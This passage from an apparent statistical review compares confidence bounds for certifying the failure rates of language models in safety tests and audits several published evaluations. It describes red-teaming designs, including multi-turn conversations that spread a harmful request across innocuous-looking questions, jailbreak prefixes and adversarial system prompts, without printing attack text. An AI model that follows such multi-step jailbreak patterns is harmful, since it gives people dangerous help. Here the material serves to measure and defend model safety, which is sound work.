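The tester has to choose λ, a number between 0 and 1, before seeing the data. If there are no failures, only the last term remains, and λ = 0.9 gives a ceiling of 0.33% for 1,000 trials, close to the exact 0.30%. But failures raise the ceiling more when λ is high, because the bound multiplies ŝ by 1.56 at λ = 0.9, compared with 0.39 at λ = 0.5. A tester can also divide δ among several values of λ and keep the lowest ceiling. The usual grid for 1,000 trials has four values, the largest of them 0.5, and its ceiling for a test with no failures is 0.88%, which is no better than Maurer and Pontil's.

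Many severity ratings have only a few levels. For these, the split-kl inequality of Wu and Seldin, as later extended to any number of levels, is a good alternative. It breaks a score into yes-or-no questions, such as "is the score at least 0.1?" and "is it 1?", and computes a KL ceiling for each. It then multiplies each ceiling by the gap between that level and the one below, and adds the results. On a scale with the levels 0, 0.1 and 1, the ceiling for 1,000 scores of 0.1 is 0.1033, very close to the minimum of 0.1027. In Wu and Seldin's simulations with 100 three-valued outcomes, the empirical Bernstein bound was the loosest of four bounds in most settings.

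### Betting against a failure rate

*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) uses an imaginary gambler to test each candidate mean m. For an upper bound, the gambler starts with one unit of money and bets before every trial that the outcome will be below m. An outcome X multiplies the money by 1 + ℓ(m − X), where ℓ sets the size of the bet and can't exceed 1/(1 − m), so the money never becomes negative. If the true mean is m, the bets are fair and the expected amount stays at one unit. By Markov's inequality, the gambler then has at most a 5% chance of finishing with 20 units or more. The tester excludes every m for which the gambler finishes with at least 20 units, and the upper bound is the highest m left.

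With the largest allowed bets, each clean trial multiplies the gambler's money by 1/(1 − m). After 1,000 clean trials the gambler has at least 20 units if (1 − m)^1000 ≤ 0.05, the same condition that gives the exact binomial ceiling of 0.299%. But a single failure would take all the money, and the test could then not rule out any failure rate. If the bets are half as large, a failure takes only half the money, but the ceiling for a clean test rises to 0.60%.

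The gambler may also adjust each bet to the outcomes so far. Under Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's rules, the gambler bets more when the scores have varied little, so the interval adapts to the variance without a separate bound on σ. Their simpler closed-form interval uses a sample variance, and its width approaches that of Bernstein's inequality with a known variance as the test grows. Maurer and Pontil's two-sided 95% interval remains about 9% wider however large the test. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's intervals can depend on the order of the trials, so the tester should fix the order and the betting rule in advance.

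*STaR-Bets* (Voráček and Orabona, 2025) improved the betting method for tests with a fixed number of trials. The gambler bases each bet on how many trials are left and how much the money still has to grow, and stops betting once the money reaches the target. Voráček and Orabona describe the empirical Bernstein bound as "usually weak because of the additive terms". In their simulations with 1,000 yes-or-no outcomes, the betting bounds were very close to those of the best specialized method.

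*Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) gives confidence intervals that hold simultaneously at every sample size, so testers can check their results repeatedly. For large samples, these intervals are narrower than those from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's closed-form version. *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means* (2026) extends the approach to outcomes with no maximum, provided the tester knows an upper bound on their moment generating function. If 1,000 yes-or-no trials produce no failures, none of these refinements can bring the upper bound on the failure rate below the exact binomial bound.

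## The two bounds computed on the same results

For yes-or-no outcomes, the KL bound is never higher than the empirical Bernstein bound. For graded scores, the empirical Bernstein bound can be lower, but at 95% confidence this happens only if the scores vary little and total more than about 7 over the whole test. Scores in tests for rare, serious harms usually total less than that, so the KL bound is usually tighter for these tests even when scores are graded.

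### A proof for yes-or-no outcomes

Huang, Wu and Wang (2026), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, prove the result for yes-or-no outcomes as Lemma E.1. Their paper is about surveys in which a language model stands in for human respondents, but the lemma is not specific to surveys. Let x be the observed failure rate, u a possible true rate above it, and b = L/n, where L = ln(1/δ) as before.

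1. As t moves up from x, kl(x, t) starts at zero and has slope (t − x)/(t(1 − t)). So kl(x, u) is the integral of (t − x)/(t(1 − t)) from t = x to t = u.
2. The denominator t(1 − t) is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with failure rate t. It can't grow faster than t itself, so between x and u it is at most x(1 − x) + |u − x|. Putting in this larger denominator makes the integral smaller and easy to solve:

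 kl(x, u) ≥ (u − x)² / (2(x(1 − x) + |u − x|)).

3. The KL bound is the largest u for which kl(x, u) ≤ b. Any such u satisfies (u − x)² ≤ 2x(1 − x)b + 2b(u − x), a quadratic inequality in u − x. Solving it gives

 u − x ≤ b + √(b² + 2x(1 − x)b) ≤ √(2x(1 − x)b) + 2b.

4. Maurer and Pontil's margin is √(2VM/n) + 7M/(3(n − 1)), where M = ln(2/δ). For yes-or-no outcomes V is x(1 − x) · n/(n − 1), which is at least x(1 − x). M is larger than L, 7/3 is larger than 2, and n − 1 is smaller than n. The margin is therefore larger than the one in step 3.

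Huang and colleagues allow for errors in both directions and use ln(2/δ) in both bounds. The KL bound is still lower, so its advantage doesn't depend on the larger logarithm in the empirical Bernstein bound. But their experiments use the empirical Bernstein bound, even for maths questions that students got right or wrong, where the KL bound would be tighter for the same number of answers.

The exact binomial bound is at or below the KL bound, so it is also below the empirical Bernstein bound for any set of yes-or-no results. Pinsker's inequality implies that Hoeffding's bound is above the KL bound, and *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves directly that the exact interval always lies inside Hoeffding's. Only the order of the empirical Bernstein and Hoeffding bounds depends on the data.

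### The four bounds side by side

The table gives one-sided 95% ceilings.

| Failures | Exact binomial | KL | Empirical Bernstein | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.86% | 3.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.47% | 0.57% | 1.23% | 4.0% |
| 300 in 1,000 | 32.5% | 33.6% | 34.8% | 33.9% |
| 0 in 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.030% | 0.086% | 1.22% |
| 5 in 10,000 | 0.105% | 0.126% | 0.197% | 1.27% |
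| 50 in 10,000 | 0.63% | 0.69% | 0.78% | 1.72% |

The empirical Bernstein ceiling is 2.9 times the KL ceiling when 10,000 trials produce no failures, 1.6 times with five failures and 1.1 times with 50. The additive term matters less as failures accumulate. The logarithms in the two bounds still differ, so the empirical Bernstein margin above the observed rate stays about 11% wider than the KL margin no matter how large the test is.

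To certify a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 without seeing a failure, the KL bound needs 29,956 trials, the empirical Bernstein bound about 86,000 and Hoeffding's bound about 150 million. If the model fails once, the exact bound needs about 47,400 trials, the KL bound 57,400 and the empirical Bernstein bound 123,000.

Hoeffding's bound is tighter than the empirical Bernstein bound only in the row with 300 failures. With 1,000 yes-or-no trials, this happens whenever the observed rate is between about 14% and 86%. The variance is then so close to its maximum of 1/4 that measuring it tightens the bound by less than the additive term loosens it. Hoeffding's bound is also tighter in tests with fewer than 52 trials, even if nothing fails, because the additive term alone is larger than Hoeffding's whole margin. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives an example in which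 the empirical Bernstein bound is 0.088 and Hoeffding's is 0.059, although the gap closes by 10,000 samples.

Some papers recommend the empirical Bernstein bound for rare errors after comparing it only with Hoeffding's. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) points out that a classifier with a 3% error rate has a variance of about 0.029, far below the 0.25 that Hoeffding's inequality assumes. But the KL bound is also tighter when the variance is low. With 30 errors in 1,000 trials, the upper bound on the error rate is 6.9% using Hoeffding's inequality, 5.3% using empirical Bernstein and 4.5% using KL.

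Kuchibhotla and Zheng (2021), in *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables*, found the same weakness in simulations. They drew up to 20,000 yes-or-no outcomes with a true rate of 10% and computed intervals that hold at every sample size at once. The Bernstein-type intervals were wide in small and moderate samples. All the methods were also much more cautious than required, missing the true rate in at most 0.3% of 1,000 runs when the allowed error was 5%.

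Their own interval, which was the narrowest in most cases, uses an inequality by Vidmantas Bentkus. The proof replaces the exponential curve in Chernoff's argument with a squared one that rises more slowly, so it overstates the tail probability less. The overstatement is at most a factor of e²/2, or about 3.7, relative to the worst distribution with the same variance and maximum, while Chernoff's method has no such limit. But for plain counts, a tester can compute the binomial probability directly and doesn't need either inequality.

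### Graded scores

The proof above fails for graded scores because V can be much smaller than x(1 − x). *Tighter Confidence Intervals for Rating Systems* (Nowak and Tánczos, 2019) compares the bounds by the variance each one uses: 1/4 for Hoeffding's, the mean times one minus the mean for the KL bound, and the measured variance for the empirical Bernstein bound.

If 10,000 answers all score 0.1, the measured variance is zero. The empirical Bernstein ceiling on the mean score is then about 0.1009, and the KL ceiling is 0.1075, so the KL margin above 0.1 is nearly nine times as wide.

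This reversal can't happen at δ = 0.05 until the scores add up to about 7. Even with zero variance, the empirical Bernstein margin is at least 7M/(3(n − 1)), or about 8.6/n. The KL margin depends only on the mean and n. Let S be the sum of the scores and λ be n times the KL ceiling. If the mean is small, the equation for the KL bound is approximately

λ − S − S ln(λ/S) = L.

The KL margin is 3.0/n when S is 0, 4.7/n when S is 1 and 7.6/n when S is 5, and it reaches 8.6/n when S is almost exactly 7. Below that total, the KL bound is lower than the empirical Bernstein bound whatever the variance, though the threshold is slightly higher in short tests. A total of 7 could come from seven answers with the highest severity or from 70 answers that each score 0.1. A model that rarely produces anything harmful will stay below a total of 7 in most tests.

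Above 7, which bound is tighter depends on the variance V. In large samples, the empirical Bernstein bound is tighter only if V is below about 81% of x(1 − x), because the lower variance must offset the bound's larger logarithm. In smaller samples, V must be even lower.

The next table shows the change for 10,000 answers scored 0, 0.1 or 1. The ceilings are percentages of the maximum score. The second-to-last column gives the split-kl bound, which combines separate KL ceilings for the score levels. The last column gives a bound by Gaffke.

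| Scores | Mean | KL | Empirical Bernstein | Split-kl | Gaffke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 score 0.1, the rest 0 | 0.05% | 0.126% | 0.155% | 0.105% | 0.083% |
| 500 score 0.1, the rest 0 | 0.5% | 0.69% | 0.65% | 0.59% | 0.55% |
| All score 0.1 | 10% | 10.75% | 10.09% | 10.03% | 10.03% |

The KL bound is lower than the empirical Bernstein bound with 50 mildly harmful answers, whose scores add up to 5, but higher with 500, whose scores add up to 50. The two bounds cross at about 170 such answers. The split-kl and Gaffke bounds are lower than both in every row.

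Gaffke's bound (2005) adds one imaginary answer with the maximum score to the data. It then draws random weights for the n + 1 scores, with every set of weights that adds up to 1 equally likely, and computes the weighted average. Its 95% ceiling is the value this average stays below in 95% of draws. *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026) notes that for yes-or-no outcomes this calculation gives exactly Clopper and Pearson's endpoints. Gaffke's bound therefore extends their exact binomial bound to graded scores.

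For years testers had good reason to avoid this interval, because nobody had proved that it always achieves its stated confidence. Learned-Miller and Thomas had proved this only for yes-or-no data and a closely related case. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) reports that Vlassis and Thomas have now proved it for every sample size, and recommends the interval for scores with a limited number of levels.

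Wu and Seldin's simulations cover a wider range of scores. In one set, they drew outcomes from continuous beta distributions between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and variances from 0.012 to 0.245. The KL bound was best at high variance, where most outcomes were close to 0 or 1. The empirical Bernstein bound was best at low variance, provided the sample was large enough. At the lowest variance, the formulas give an empirical Bernstein margin of about 0.018 and a KL margin of 0.039 with 1,000 outcomes. With 100 outcomes, the margins are 0.117 and 0.121.

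Wu and Seldin also simulated outcomes with three levels, −1, 0 and 1. The KL bound was tightest when the middle value never occurred, as the theory predicts, but lost this advantage as the middle value became common. The split-kl bound was at least as tight as the best of the others in most settings. They mention that replacing its KL ceilings with exact binomial ceilings makes it slightly tighter.

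Real ratings can have a low variance too. Nowak and Tánczos used votes from a cartoon caption contest, where one caption received 1,061 ratings of one to five stars, most of them three stars or fewer. Rescaled to the range from 0 to 1, these ratings have a mean of 0.28 and a variance of 0.068, a third of the 0.203 that the KL bound assumes. The KL bound therefore needed almost three times as many ratings as the best method they tested to reach a narrow interval. For wide intervals, which need fewer ratings, the empirical Bernstein bound did worse than the KL bound and needed about four times as many ratings as the best method. Their best methods use the full histogram of ratings.

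The caption ratings have a far higher mean than severity scores from a safety test, where nearly all answers score 0. Scores for rudeness or factual error might resemble the caption ratings. When a test measures the average severity of dangerous answers, the sum of the scores will often be too small for the measured variance to tighten the bound.

### Certifying language models with high error rates

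*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) contains the largest comparison of such bounds on language models. Conformal risk control lets a model decline to answer when a confidence score is too low. The tester looks for a score threshold that keeps the error rate among the remaining answers below a target, with a stated level of confidence. At each threshold, the method computes an upper bound on that error rate from calibration data, and a tighter bound can certify more thresholds.

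Kotte tested six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on eight datasets. The tasks were extracting names, answering factual questions, answering multiple-choice questions and filling in structured records. Combining these with up to six confidence scores and four error targets between 5% and 20% gave 716 configurations. The allowed error δ was 0.1. Hoeffding's bound certified 51 configurations, the empirical Bernstein bound 72 and a betting bound 80. Each method certified every configuration that the previous one did. No certified configuration exceeded its target on the test data in the main run.

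Nearly all the certificates came from the 88 configurations with a variance below 0.1. Hoeffding's bound certified 47 of these, the empirical Bernstein bound 65 and the betting bound 72. No method certified more than eight of the other 628 configurations. Most of those models made too many errors to meet the target, and no bound can certify an error rate of 10% if the true rate is 40%, unless the model declines many of the questions.

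At looser targets the order reversed, and Hoeffding's bound certified more configurations than the empirical Bernstein bound. With a target of 30%, Hoeffding's bound certified 42 of 179 configurations, the betting bound 41 and the empirical Bernstein bound 35. At 40% the counts were 57, 55 and 48. Configurations that become certifiable at these targets have high variances, so the empirical Bernstein bound gains little from measuring the variance, while its additive term still widens it. The same effect explains the row with 300 failures in the first table. Kotte derives the exact target above which the reversal becomes possible for each sample size. This threshold is lowest at 88 answered questions, where it is 16.9%, and rises toward 50% as the sample grows.

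Kotte's three main methods don't include the KL bound. If they did, testers wouldn't have to choose between Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein on the tasks with right-or-wrong answers, because the KL bound is never higher than either. In a further check, Kotte tried a similar method, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which takes the lower of the KL bound and a second bound based on the binomial distribution. The combined bound is never looser than Hoeffding's, and six of its 479 certificates (about 1.3%) failed on test data, well within the allowed 10%.

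The average error rates in this study ran from 3% for structured records to 80% for the hardest factual questions. All of them are far above the ceiling of 1 in 10,000 that a tester may need for severe harms. The ranking of 51, 72 and 80 is good evidence about ordinary mistakes, but the first table is a better guide for a test with few or no failures.

### A published table that does not match its formulas

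Published papers can contain errors in these calculations. In *Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios*, a workshop paper from AAAI 2026, Zhang and Kang gave a coding agent 1,200 programming problems and counted a result as unsafe if the program failed to compile, crashed or called a forbidden function. For an observed rate of 0.142, they report a 95% upper limit of 0.171 from Hoeffding's bound and 0.157 from the empirical Bernstein bound, and conclude that the second bound is much tighter.

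Their printed formulas give about 0.181 for both. The Hoeffding formula in the paper is the two-sided version, with a margin of √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), which is 0.039 for n = 1,200. The empirical Bernstein formula is an older form with larger constants,

√(2V ln(3/δ)/n) + 3 ln(3/δ)/n.

For yes-or-no outcomes with a rate of 0.142, V is 0.122, so the two terms are 0.029 and 0.010. They also add up to 0.039, so the empirical Bernstein bound does not have its claimed advantage here.

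No single sample size explains both reported ceilings. The Hoeffding ceiling of 0.171 would require about 2,190 trials, and the empirical Bernstein ceiling of 0.157 about 5,960. If the agent worked in smaller batches, as one passage suggests, the correct ceilings would be even higher than 0.181. Using the one-sided Hoeffding bound and Maurer and Pontil's constants lowers both ceilings only to 0.177. The KL bound gives 0.167, and the exact binomial bound for 170 failures in 1,200 trials is about 0.159, which is still above the reported 0.157. Zhang and Kang's results for a web-browsing agent, with an observed rate of 0.089, have the same problem, because one bound would require about 2,350 trials and the other 4,440.

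Two other results in the paper conflict with its definitions. Zhang and Kang define a "conformal" certificate as the smallest value with at least 95% of the risk scores at or below it. If 14.2% of the scores are 1 and the rest are 0, that value is 1, but the paper reports 0.154. The paper also defines coverage as the proportion of 20 repeated runs in which the ceiling held. That proportion must be a multiple of 5%, but the table lists 95.4% and 94.9%.

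Whatever caused these discrepancies, the reported ceilings are too low for the stated 95% confidence with 1,200 trials. Readers can check this because the paper gives its formulas, the observed rate and the number of problems. A safety report that gives only the final ceiling doesn't allow this check.

### Choosing a bound

For yes-or-no outcomes, testers should use the exact binomial bound, which is never higher than the other three. It also suits graded scores that have been relabelled as above or below a severity threshold. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) found that converting continuous scores to yes-or-no outcomes in this way and applying the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) bound gave less error in small samples than bounding the mean of the raw scores with Hoeffding's or Bernstein's inequality.

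The KL bound is better when someone needs a formula, for example in a proof or to plan the size of a test. It is also useful for checking other people's results on graded scores, because it requires only the mean and the number of trials, which published reports often give without the variance. For rare failures with graded severities, the KL bound is a safe default if the scores add up to less than about 7.

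Bounds that adapt to the variance are worth using for a mean score when the scores vary little and sum to well above 7. The empirical Bernstein bound is the simplest of these but seldom the tightest. Split-kl suits scales with a few levels, and Gaffke's bound suits independent trials on any bounded scale. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) describes Gaffke's interval as the previous best in experiments, but says it can fail if trials depend on one another, even when each trial has the same expected score given the earlier ones. Betting bounds remain valid in that case, and the paper names STaR-Bets as the best performer there.

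The tester should choose the bound before seeing the scores. A tester who computes both the KL and empirical Bernstein ceilings for graded data and reports the lower one has two chances of error, so each ceiling needs an error allowance of δ/2. For 1,000 clean trials, halving the allowance raises the KL ceiling from 0.30% to 0.37%.

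## Tests on benchmarks and on stated prompt distributions

A tester can make trials independent by writing a program that generates test prompts at random. The program defines the test distribution Q, and each run produces a new prompt. *Lumos* (2025), a framework for certifying language-model systems, describes the usual procedure: draw N prompts from Q, count the acceptable answers, and compute a Clopper-Pearson interval from the two numbers. Researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and their collaborators have built several tests of this kind, which differ in what they sample.

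### Conversations drawn from a graph

Some attackers spread a harmful request over several turns of a conversation so that each question looks innocent. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) defined a probability distribution over such conversations in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* and presented their method, C3LLM, at ICLR 2026.

The study started from 68 harmful goals in HarmBench, a public benchmark, with 28 on chemical and biological harm and 40 on cybercrime. For each goal, three language models wrote milder questions about related subjects, such as a person who once worked on the substance. One hundred of these questions became the nodes of a graph. An edge joins two questions if their measured similarity in meaning is between 0.4 and 0.8, so neighbors are related but not near-duplicates.

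A test conversation is a random walk of five questions. The walk is a Markov process, which means that the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. Here the state includes both the current question and the set of questions already used, so no question comes up twice. There are four versions of the walk:

- The random version picks each question from all the unused ones and ignores the edges. With probability 0.2, it puts a jailbreak (a text meant to defeat the model's safety training) in front of the question.
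- The path version picks the last question first and then walks backward along the edges.
- The targeted path version does the same, but its last question must closely resemble the harmful goal.
- The adaptive version walks forward. If the model answers a question, neighbors at least as close to the harmful goal get 2.5 times the weight of the others. If the model refuses, the weights are reversed.

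In the adaptive version, each question depends on the model's last answer, but the trials are still independent because a trial is a whole conversation and every conversation starts afresh. (Kaur counts attack campaigns in the same way.)

For every goal and version, Wang and colleagues drew 50 conversations and computed a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval. The certified quantity is the probability that a conversation drawn by this walk on this graph contains at least one answer that GPT-4o labels harmful.

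For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the median interval for the random version was 72% to 94%, which corresponds to 42 or 43 harmful conversations out of 50. For Claude Sonnet 4 on chemical and biological goals, the median interval was 0.1% to 10.6% in all four versions, which corresponds to one harmful conversation out of 50. Claude Sonnet 4 did much worse on cybercrime, with a median interval of about 20% to 47% in two versions.

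Fifty test conversations can show that a model is unsafe but are too few to show that it is safe, because the upper end of the interval is 7.1% even when none of them is harmful. Wang and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 may be acceptable in a third category, illegal activities, where its median upper ends were between 8.9% and 13.7%. A rate of 8.9% would mean 89,000 harmful conversations in a million. They chose 50 because the intervals seemed to stabilize at about that number, but the upper end for a test with no harmful conversations keeps falling, to 3.6% with 100 conversations.

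Pooling the goals would also have lowered the ceilings. Suppose each of the 28 chemical and biological goals produced one harmful conversation out of 50. The one-sided ceiling for each goal would be 9.1%. The pooled 1,400 conversations would include 28 failures, and the ceiling on the average rate across the goals would be 2.7%.

### Random prefixes around fixed prompts

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, present LLMCert-B, a method that tests whether a model's answers change with the demographic group in the prompt. Each test uses a small set of prompts that are identical except for the group, such as the same sentence about a profession with a man and with a woman. The prompts stay fixed across trials, and only the text in front of them is randomized. In each trial, the program puts the same random prefix before every prompt in the set, and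 a bias detector compares the answers.

The prefixes come from three distributions. The first consists of random tokens (words or word fragments). The second takes a well-known jailbreak, mixes in instructions from other jailbreaks and replaces a few tokens at random. The third adds random noise to the jailbreak's numerical representation inside the model, which is possible only with open models.

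Chaudhary and colleagues drew 50 prefixes for each prompt set and again used two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals. The intervals bound the probability of an unbiased answer, so the upper bound on the failure rate is one minus the interval's lower end. Averaged over 250 prompt sets about gender, the interval for GPT-4 with mixed jailbreaks was 80% to 96%, which gives an average upper bound of 20% on biased answers. GPT-4's answers were unbiased 99.8% of the time without a prefix and 99.9% with the original jailbreak. Mistral-7B's answers were unbiased 100% of the time without a prefix, but its interval with mixed jailbreaks was 22% to 42%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's interval was 92% to 100%, close to the best possible result with 50 trials.

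The intervals bound how often the detector reports bias, but the detector agreed with human judgment in only 76% of cases. If the two also disagreed on 24% of the tested answers, a ceiling of 7% on detected bias would allow a rate of up to 31% (7% + 24%) as judged by people. The detector also counts refusals as unbiased, and in several tests GPT-4, Claude and Llama passed by declining to answer.

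### Exact calculations on sampled prompts

When a tester draws a random prompt and samples one answer, both the prompt and the answer are random. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) samples only the prompts and calculates the answer probabilities. A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response. BEAVER builds a tree of possible responses, always extending the most probable unfinished one. An automatic checker labels each finished response as acceptable or a violation.

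The probability of a violation is at least the total probability of the violations found so far, and at most that total plus the probability of everything still unexplored. Both limits hold with certainty, so there is no δ. In a toy example, a model has to write a command that lists files. After eight tree expansions, acceptable responses have a total probability of 58%, violations 9% and unexplored responses 33%. The probability of a violation is therefore between 9% and 42%.

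To cover more than one prompt, Wadhwa and colleagues paired ordinary requests with adversarial system prompts (instructions that come before the user's message). This produced 5,000 pairs for toxic language, 4,096 for insecure code and 10,000 for leaked email addresses. They tested five open-weight models on 300 randomly drawn pairs per task. A prompt counts as risky if BEAVER proves that the probability of a violation is above 10%, as safe if it proves that it is not, and as open if it can prove neither.

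Two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals bound the share of prompts that BEAVER classifies as risky. On toxicity, BEAVER classified 279 of 300 prompts as risky for Llama-3.3-70B, which gives an interval of 89.5% to 95.6%. For Qwen3-4B it classified 54 of 300 as risky, which gives 13.8% to 22.8%. On leaked addresses, the lower bound was above 42% for all five models.

The share of prompts that are truly risky for Qwen3-4B could exceed 22.8%, as Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge, because the count treats the 104 of 300 prompts that BEAVER left unresolved as not risky. Counting all 104 as risky raises the count to 158 and the upper end to 58%.

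The share of risky prompts is also not the same as the failure rate, which is the probability that a random prompt and one answer to it end in a violation. But the same calculations can give a ceiling on the failure rate if we treat each prompt's upper limit as a graded score between 0 and 1. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, these limits average 31.6%, and the one-sided KL bound for 300 scores with that mean is 38%. *C-SafeGen* (2026), a method for certifying guardrails on generated text, also uses the KL bound and combines it with a binomial bound, since either can be tighter.

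BEAVER requires access to the model's next-token probabilities. The tests also cut responses off at 32 tokens, or 16 for email addresses, so the ceiling doesn't cover violations after that point.

### The choice of distribution

All three methods give valid intervals for Q, but their designers chose Q, and a different choice can change the result greatly. Wang and colleagues also asked each model their 100 questions per goal one at a time. On cybercrime, the lower end of the certified interval was more than five percentage points above the failure rate for these single questions in 157 of 160 tests of DeepSeek-R1 and 95 of 160 tests of Claude Sonnet 4. When they asked the questions in the original groups of five, those counts fell to 22 and 16. Most of the difference therefore came from asking the questions within a conversation.

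A designer who chooses an easy prompt distribution Q will get a low upper bound on the failure rate, and that bound will be statistically correct. GPT-4 would have looked almost free of gender bias in a test without mixed jailbreaks. The choice of Q can also affect how models rank. DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral-Large helped write the questions for C3LLM and were the two riskiest models in the test. They may be less safe, or they may be more willing to answer questions written in their own style, and we can't tell which from these results.

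A ceiling limits only the average failure rate under Q, even when Q covers a very large number of prompts. The random walk on 100 questions can produce about nine billion different sequences, and the random-token prefixes include every jailbreak of the chosen length, known or unknown. But a jailbreak that Q produces once in a billion draws adds almost nothing to the average, even if it always works. If attackers learn of it and use it every day, the failure rate in deployment can be far above the ceiling.

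### Fixed benchmarks

Most public safety tests use a fixed list of prompts rather than a random sample, so an upper bound applies only to the average failure rate over that list. Developers usually want to draw conclusions about a wider class of harmful requests, so they must assume that the list behaves like a random sample from that class. In 2023, Anthropic's *Claude 2* announcement described the prompts in an internal test as a "large representative set of harmful prompts". To check this claim, readers would need to know which population the prompts represent and how the developer selected them. Kaur found that two popular benchmarks look quite unlike ordinary user queries.

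In July 2026, Kaur audited eight test suites to see what a clean result on each could establish. The audit combined the number of prompts in each suite with assumed failure rates, without running any models. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company that may have a commercial interest in how people regard standard benchmarks, but the calculations are easy to check and Kaur argues against dismissing benchmarks as worthless.

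AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so the upper bound on the failure rate after a run with no failures is 0.57%. The largest suite, 2,100 prompts from SafetyBench, has an upper bound of 0.14%, but it tests knowledge about safety with multiple-choice questions, so even a perfect score wouldn't bound the rate of harmful outputs. The smallest suite, 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, measures how often a model needlessly refuses them.

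The table gives Kaur's figures for the probability that a model passes a test without a single failure.

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would thus pass AdvBench cleanly 59% of the time.

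### Kaur's evidence threshold

Kaur also calculates how much a clean test should change a decision-maker's beliefs. The calculation compares a high failure rate p with an acceptable rate, which in the main examples is half as large. A clean test of n prompts multiplies the odds of the high rate by

Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n ≈ exp(−np/2).

For p = 0.1% and 520 prompts, Λ is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should assign the high rate a probability of 44% afterward.

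The evidence threshold τ is the largest value of Λ that would justify releasing the model. It depends on the prior odds O of the high rate and on L, the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay. Release is justified if the odds after the test, O × Λ, are at most 1/L, so τ = 1/(LO). If an unsafe release is 100 times as costly as a delay and the odds start out even, τ is 0.01. Setting Λ equal to τ gives the number of clean prompts the tester needs:

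n ≈ 2 ln(1/τ)/p.

For τ = 0.01, the exact formula gives 915 prompts at a failure rate of 1 in 100, 9,204 at 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 at 1 in 10,000.

The same formula gives the lowest failure rate that a test of at most N prompts can address, which is 2 ln(1/τ)/N. Kaur sets N at 100,000. The lowest rate is then about 1 in 11,000 for τ = 0.01 and about 1 in 72,000 for a much weaker threshold of τ = 0.5. Below that rate, even 100,000 prompts without a failure don't meet the threshold, and Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence.

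The boundary depends on the assumed budget. A tester who could run ten million independent prompts would lower it by a factor of 100. Computing costs may allow that, but writing ten million truly different prompts about one kind of harm would be difficult. The boundary also depends on the acceptable rate. If that rate were zero instead of p/2, the tester would need half as many prompts.

Kaur reports that for common harms, a clean run can be stronger evidence than a single failure. At p = 1% with 520 prompts, a clean run favors the lower rate by a factor of 14 and a single failure favors it by a factor of 7, so the clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence on a logarithmic scale. Both results favor the lower rate because the higher rate predicts about five failures. The comparison therefore doesn't mean that a clean run would outweigh a failure that favored the higher rate.

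Comparing two models' failure rates takes more prompts than testing whether one model's rate is below a set maximum. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 23%.

### Families of similar prompts

Benchmarks often include many versions of one prompt, and a model that refuses one version is likely to refuse the others. If the benchmark is meant to represent a wider class of requests, these versions provide less information about that class than the same number of unrelated prompts would.

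Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts from the same family. For m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The observed failure rate is then only as precise as one from n/3.4 independent prompts, or about 29% of n.

Putting this reduced number into the binomial formula does not properly account for correlation. For 500 clean prompts in 20 families of 25, the reduced number is 147, which raises the ceiling from 0.60% to 2.0%. The design effect corrects the variance of the observed rate, but the ceiling depends on the probability of seeing no failures, which correlation changes by a different amount. The reduced number is also usually a fraction, and the binomial formula needs a whole number of trials.

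Kaur instead recommends modeling the correlation directly, for example with a beta-binomial model. In this model, each family has its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution with mean p. With s = 1/ρ − 1, the probability that a family of m prompts has no failures is

Π (j = 0 to m − 1) of [s(1 − p) + j]/(s + j).

In the example, s is 9. Raising the product to the 20th power for the 20 families and setting the result to 0.05 gives a ceiling of 1.2%. The reduced-number shortcut gives a ceiling about two-thirds too high.

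The tester still has to know ρ but can't estimate it from a test with no failures, because every family has the same result. Earlier tests that did find failures could provide an estimate. Without one, the safe choice is to assume that all the prompts in a family pass or fail together, which leaves 20 independent trials and a ceiling of 13.9%. If some prompts fail, the tester can treat each family's share of failures as a graded score and compute the KL bound for the 20 scores, which requires no value for ρ. Either way, adding new families lowers the ceiling much more reliably than adding new versions of old prompts.

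### Rates per prompt and per response

Several answers to the same prompt also form a family. Kaur's Claude 2 example has 328 prompts with five answers each, and four of the prompts were flagged. The published counts are enough to calculate a 95% interval for the rate per prompt, with an upper end of 3.09%, but not a rate per response.

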